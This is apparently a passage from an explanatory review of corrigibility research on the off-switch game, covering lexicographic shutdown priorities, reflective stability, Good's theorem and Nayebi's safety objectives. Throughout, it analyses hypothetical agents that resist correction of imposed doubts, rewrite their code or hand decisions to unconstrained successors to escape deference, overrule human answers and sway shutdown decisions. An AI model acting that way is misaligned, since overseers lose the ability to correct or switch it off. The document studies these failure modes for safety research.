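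They also argue that obeying a shutdown instruction needs a different kind of utility. Suppose a robot gets a utility of 10 for obeying and up to 5 for each task it completes. It obeys with one task left, but with three left it could earn 15 by carrying on, so it disobeys. A larger bonus for obeying fails in the same way once there are enough tasks. An infinite bonus would make all obedient plans equally good, so the robot could no longer tell good work from bad.

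Their solution is a lexicographic utility, which works like alphabetical order. The robot first compares plans by whether they follow the shutdown instruction and uses their results only to break ties, so no number of completed tasks can outweigh obedience. Mathematicians call such a utility *non-Archimedean* because no number of lower-priority gains can equal a higher-priority one.

Benavoli and colleagues warn that a robot may not learn this priority from people's choices. If the data don't record whether someone had asked for a shutdown, the robot learns to prefer whichever outcome people chose more often. It would then try either to cause shutdowns or to prevent them, whatever the current instruction. They therefore think it is more sensible to build in the priority and let the robot learn only preferences about tasks.

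This kind of obedience does not depend on uncertainty, so it need not fade as the robot learns. But absolute priorities work only for clear rules. If "do not kill" always came first, a robot could never drive a car, because every trip risks a fatal accident. "Shut down when told" is easier to follow, as long as something can safely take over, as a pilot does when the autopilot switches off.

### Replies to the critics

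Some critics say that an agent with little evidence should use a set of probability distributions instead of one. Benavoli and colleagues reply that this confuses how a robot learns with what it learns, since a robot can use ordinary Bayesian updating to learn that a person's preferences are incomplete. They answer the objection that exact updating takes too much computation by arguing that approximate updating is still better than ignoring uncertainty, as their simulations suggested.

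Other critics object that expected utility theory makes assumptions that real preferences violate, such as that a person's tastes are independent of her beliefs. Benavoli and colleagues agree, and have their robot learn how much she values each action without separating her tastes from her beliefs. They also argue that a person has no reason to lie to a robot that is trying to maximise her payoff, though this may change when several people and robots are involved.

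They have not yet solved the problem raised by Garber and colleagues, that a human and an AI may hold different beliefs about the world, and they accept that it undermines their own guarantees as well as those of the original off-switch game. They also leave open what happens if a robot does not update its beliefs as the model assumes, or if it accepts a loss now to control the shutdown button later. In their shutdown model, the robot chooses after the human has decided whether she wants a shutdown. The lexicographic priority makes the robot obey her decision, but does not stop it from trying to influence that decision beforehand.

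## Whether an agent would keep its imposed uncertainty

A variance floor or a built-in doubt protects people only while the agent keeps it. An agent that can edit its own code, build a successor or pass a decision to another system may be able to get rid of it.

A feature of an agent is *reflectively stable* if the agent would keep it when free to redesign itself or build a successor. The standard example in Arbital's *Reflective stability* is a paperclip maximiser, which builds only other paperclip maximisers because anything else would make fewer paperclips. A satisficer, which accepts any plan that is good enough, is not reflectively stable. It would accept building another satisficer, but it might also build a maximiser, since a maximiser's results would be good enough too.

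Imposed uncertainty could be unstable. If a robot works out that its designers made it less sure of the reward than its evidence warrants, it may expect to serve its owner better with a more precise estimate. That depends on whether the designers built the uncertainty into its beliefs, how it updates them, or how it turns them into decisions.

### Doubt in the beliefs

The robot reserves a 2% chance that its readings measure something other than what the human wants. After 60 readings, it expects to gain 0.06 each time it defers to her. If it deleted the reserve, it would stop deferring and, by its present beliefs, lose 0.06 per decision, so it would rather keep the reserve. A robot built without the reserve expects deferring to lose 0.02, so it would rather its designers did not add one.

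Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* makes the same point about goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he judges the result by the values he has now. Arbital extends this to an agent's prior over goals. The prior and the evidence the agent can collect together determine the reward function it will end up with. A new prior that leads to a different reward function is much like a new goal to the agent, so the agent has the same reason to resist it. This resistance preserves an imposed doubt, along with any mistakes the designers made. If they later decide that the 2% should have been 10%, the robot has a reason to stop them from changing it.

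Learning that the designers added the doubt on purpose makes little difference to the robot. If they would have added it whether or not the readings were sound, the fact that they added it is no evidence about the readings. The robot also has no neutral beliefs to fall back on, since its whole prior came from the same designers.

However, an agent can abandon an imposed belief if it leads to bad predictions. When the designers tell the robot that its readings have a noise variance of 64 instead of the true 4, the robot expects two readings to differ by about 11, but they typically differ by about 3. If the robot initially gave the true variance even a one-in-a-million chance, it would consider the two values equally likely after about 15 readings. The 2% reserve avoids this problem because it doesn't change what readings the robot expects. An imposed belief is therefore safest from the agent's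 own scrutiny when nothing the agent observes can contradict it.

The variance floor changes the robot's decisions without changing its posterior. After 60 readings, each deferral loses an expected 0.02 under that posterior, so the robot would expect to gain 20 over a thousand decisions by removing the floor. It would keep the floor only if it also used the inflated variance to judge changes to itself. The designers would have to make it use that variance to judge every other way of avoiding the floor too, such as letting a second AI with no floor make the decision.

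### Good's theorem

Good's 1967 theorem describes the value of information to an agent with no flaw in how it learns. This helps in working out what an agent with such a flaw would do about it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes a neglected 1931 forerunner of the theorem, and Frank Ramsey had sketched the idea in the 1920s.

In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth illustrates this with a race between two horses, A and B. Overall, they are equally likely to win, and a bet on either pays 1 if it wins and loses 2 if it doesn't. Rain and sun are equally likely. A has a 3/4 chance of winning in the rain, and B has a 3/4 chance in the sun.

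| | Rain | Sun | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on A | 0.25 | −1.25 | −0.5 |
| Bet on B | −1.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Don't bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a forecast, the gambler has to pick a row, and the best average is 0. With an accurate forecast, she can pick the best entry in each column, for an average of 0.25. In general, for possible results e and actions a,

Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ E[value of a | e] ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) × E[value of a | e]

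The left side is the value of learning first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The inequality holds because the best entry in a column is never lower than the entry in any particular row. Learning is strictly better unless one action is best whatever the result.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms lists the proof's assumptions. The agent maximises expected utility, and its own choice is not evidence about the state of the world. Looking must not change the options or what they are worth, as it would if someone lit their only match to check that it was dry. The agent must also be certain that it will update by conditionalisation and then choose the best action. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who has no reason to want an experiment, because he expects his captor to insert a worm into his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever it shows.

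### Why an agent would want to conditionalise

Conditionalisation is the ordinary Bayesian rule. After learning e, an agent's new probability for a hypothesis is its old probability for that hypothesis given e.

Neth cites several defences of the rule. David Lewis argued that a bookmaker can exploit anyone who plans to update in another way, by selling her a series of bets that each look fair when she buys them but together lose money whatever happens. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace argued that, judged by an agent's beliefs before the evidence arrives, conditionalising is the plan expected to leave it closest to the truth. The formula above suggests a more practical reason, which is that an agent choosing today what to do after each possible result would choose the actions that conditionalising recommends.

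Critics of conditionalisation include Igor Douven, who argues that giving extra credit to the hypothesis that best explains the evidence can lead to the truth faster in some circumstances. Even if an agent should conditionalise, it doesn't follow that it will, or that it should be certain it will. Neth compares this to planning to run a 10K race while accepting that one may not finish.

For designers who want a slow learner, these defences are bad news, because they give the slow learner a reason to change.

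### Paying to escape slow updating

Suppose a robot is deciding whether to repaint an old chair. Repainting is worth 10 if the owner wants it done and −30 if she treasures the old paint, and the robot thinks both equally likely. Tomorrow she will sort her furniture into a pile to repair and a pile to leave alone. Nine times in ten, the pile she puts the chair in matches what she wants. The robot can also ask her, and she would answer correctly, but the interruption carries a penalty of 4.

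If the chair goes on the repair pile, a robot that conditionalises becomes 90% sure that she wants it repainted. Repainting is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 and asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, so it repaints. A robot with a learning rate of 0.4 becomes only 71% sure. It values repainting at −1.7 and asking at 3.1, so it asks. If the chair goes on the other pile, both robots leave it alone.

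Tonight, the slow robot already believes that if the chair goes on the repair pile, there is a 90% chance she wants it repainted. Given that belief, updating fully tomorrow would be worth 0.5 × 6 = 3, and updating slowly would be worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The robot would therefore give up as much as 0.5 tonight to get rid of its learning rate, and would then repaint the chair without asking her.

The robot would need to do more than write itself a note, because tomorrow it will think 71% is the right figure and ignore the note. It has to rewrite its code, set a machine to start painting automatically, or leave the decision to a system that conditionalises. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, use Odysseus to explain this kind of planning. He knows the sirens' song will make him jump overboard, so while he can still think clearly, he has his crew tie him to the mast. *Non-Bayesian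 updating* models an agent that gives too much weight to its old beliefs or to new data, and that expects to do so when it plans.

The slow robot still wants to see where the chair goes, but an agent that expects to overreact to what it sees may prefer not to look. In Neth's example, Ann can bet on the second toss of a fair coin, winning 1 if she is right and losing 2 if she is wrong. She fears that if she sees the first toss, she will fall for the gambler's fallacy and become 90% sure that the second will land the other way. She would then take a bet worth −0.5 by her present beliefs. If she thinks she will do this with probability ε, seeing the first toss is worth −ε/2, so she should look away. Neth stresses that Ann's doubt about herself is enough to make looking away the right choice, even if she would never commit the fallacy.

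### Doubt in a worst-case rule

An agent that plans for the worst case may refuse information even if it trusts itself to update perfectly. Bradley and Steele describe two urns, X and Y, with ten marbles each. Together the urns hold ten black and ten white marbles, but how they are divided is unknown. A coin toss picks an urn, and a marble is drawn from it. A bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

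Before the agent knows which urn the coin flip selected, the chance of black is exactly 50% however the marbles are divided, so the bet is worth 1. Once it learns that the urn is X, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 100%. The worst case for the bet is now −1, so the agent declines it and gets 0. The same happens if the urn is Y. Since the agent can foresee this, it would give up as much as 1 to avoid finding out which urn it is. If the information came from its owner, the agent would prefer that she not share it.

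This agent also has a reason to drop its caution. Its best plan now is to bet regardless of what it hears. A successor that assumed five black marbles in each urn would do that, so by the agent's own worst-case standard, the overconfident successor is worth 1 and the agent's cautious future self is worth 0. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) gives a general condition under which the best worst-case plan, chosen in advance, does not depend on the new information.

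The trouble arises when an agent decides again after learning something. A Lavaland robot that chooses one route and never gets more evidence has no such reason to rewrite itself. Bradley and Steele also defend a more permissive rule, which rejects an option only if another is better under every probability distribution the agent considers possible. They prove that this rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, though it sometimes permits the agent to do so.

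### Why deference is not guaranteed

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth uses these results to argue against the off-switch theorem. One objection is that an AI might not value learning about people's preferences. Designers may want an AI that is sensitive to risk, or one that uses a range of probabilities when it has little evidence. Both kinds of agent sometimes reject free information.

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser can do the same if, like Ann, it doubts its own updating, and an AI would have good reasons for such doubt. Both exact and approximate conditionalisation are NP-hard, meaning that no known method does either efficiently in every case. A capable AI would also know that it is a physical system whose updating could malfunction. Neth points out that if the agent assigns any chance to such a failure, there is some decision for which it should refuse information. An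 agent with an imposed learning rate is an extreme case, because it knows it will not conditionalise.

It is less clear how often this would matter. In the coin example, if Ann thought she had a 1 in 1,000 chance of committing the fallacy, she would lose only 0.0005 by looking. Any even slightly useful information would make up for that.

Neth's other objection is stronger. Even an AI that values learning may doubt that it will learn what people actually want. After the year of bookings, Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, so he should defer to her only if she is right at least about 99% of the time. By the same arithmetic, if her judgement is perfect but her answers can mislead him, he stops deferring once the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%. The connection could garble her words, or she could be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically.

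An agent can value information without deferring. Suppose the chance of a misleading answer is 2%, and Rob listens to Alice but keeps the final say. If she seems to say no, Rob still sees a 16% chance that she wants the hotel. Booking it is then worth about 2.8 on average, so he books it anyway. Listening doesn't harm Rob, in line with Good's theorem, but it doesn't help Alice, because he books the hotel whichever answer he hears. In the off-switch game, deferring means giving up the option of overruling her, and Good's theorem doesn't cover information that requires giving up an option.

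Designers could try to make Rob believe that people never send misleading signals. Neth replies that an AI needs an accurate picture of human psychology for many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. The imposed belief would also be unstable, since Rob would keep meeting people whose behavior contradicts it.

Neth accepts that it can be reasonable for Rob to overrule an unreliable answer if his prior is reasonable, but with a strange prior this can go very badly. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify a reward function correctly, and specifying the right prior is presumably just as hard. In an example Neth borrows from Russell, an AI has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI is confident enough in the plan and doubtful enough about people's answers, it goes ahead without asking.

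Neth concedes that an AI might still defer most of the time. But one failure could be irreversible, and misleading signals are too common to assume that failures would be rare. It is therefore hard to prove that an AI will be beneficial. Strong assumptions about how the AI reasons and what it can learn allow useful proofs but may not hold for real systems, while weaker assumptions cover more systems but prove little. Neth leaves open whether some assumptions in between would be enough, and does not object to the broader idea of teaching AI systems what people want as they go along.

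### A successor without the handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen put their agent's pessimism in its prior, where it should be fairly stable. The rule that hands control to a mentor is separate code. The part of the agent that maximises reward plans as though it will never hand over control, so it has no reason to build the same rule into a successor.

The agent might write a faster program that pursues its rewards but leaves out the handover, and a mentor might be unable to stop such a successor. The agent's safety theorem would rule this out if a short enough program could recognise an unconstrained successor, but telling one apart from ordinary software might take a long program. Ebtekar and Cohen list preventing unsafe successors among the problems for future work.

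### What might keep the doubt in place

An agent may want to change itself but not know how. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* distinguishes wanting stable preferences from having the skill to keep them through a redesign. A less advanced agent may not understand what each change would do, and may be too cautious to try any. That could protect an imposed doubt for some time, but only if the agent has no easier way to avoid the doubt. The chair robot needs very little skill to pass its decision to a system that updates faster. An agent with little skill could also lose a doubt it meant to keep.

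There is little evidence on whether trained systems would do any of this. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) tested language models of that time for two warning signs: stepping back to reconsider what they were doing, and shifts in their preferences. Both were more common in larger and more capable models. The paper concludes that reflective stability may become a problem for alignment in future models, but it did not test imposed uncertainty.

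Designers could also make the agent value its uncertainty for its own sake, as Gandhi values not killing. The agent would have to value it enough to outweigh the reward it loses by staying uncertain. Suppose the robot with the variance floor got a one-off reward of 1 for keeping the floor. At a loss of 0.02 per decision, 50 decisions would cancel that reward, so a robot that expected to make more than 50 would remove the floor. The goal also has to cover the systems the robot builds or consults. Otherwise the robot can stay uncertain itself and leave every decision to a confident assistant.

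*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference a separate objective, so it no longer depends on the agent's uncertainty about the reward. The agent has five objectives in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing its task. It adds them up, giving each a smaller weight than the one before. For example, the weights could be 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, with each task worth between −1 and 1. Waiting for approval scores 7 and acting without approval scores −7, a difference of 14. The most the agent could gain in the same round from telling the truth (8), avoiding side effects (3) and doing its task (2) is 13, so it waits.

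Nayebi proves that, in a single round, the agent waits for approval however sure it is of the reward and however unreliable the human is. Becoming surer therefore gives it no reason to become less cautious, but the human has to approve everything it does. The guarantee that she benefits also assumes that she switches the agent off whenever her information favours doing so.

Over many rounds, the weights protect less well than the strict priorities of Benavoli and colleagues, because later rewards can add up. Nayebi's proof requires each safety margin to be larger than anything the agent could gain in later rounds. With the weights above, the smallest margin is 1 and a single later round could change the total by 40 before discounting, so the proof works only for a discount rate below 1/41. With any other weights, the rate would still have to be below 0.1, because the margin for avoiding side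 effects can never exceed that objective's weight, and the weights in a round always add up to more than 4.5 times that weight. An agent that values the next round less than a tenth as much as the present one hardly plans ahead, and would have little reason to redesign itself anyway. The design might still work for agents that plan further ahead, but the proof does not cover them.

Nayebi assumes that every agent the original creates inherits all five objectives exactly. In practice, designers would have to hard-wire the objectives and block every other way of building a successor. If an attacker overwrites the objectives, no general method can tell whether the altered agent will ever misbehave. Nayebi proves this with an agent that misbehaves only if some other program eventually stops running, which no algorithm can always predict. Checking an agent over a limited number of steps is feasible,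 but an agent can pass and still stop deferring later.
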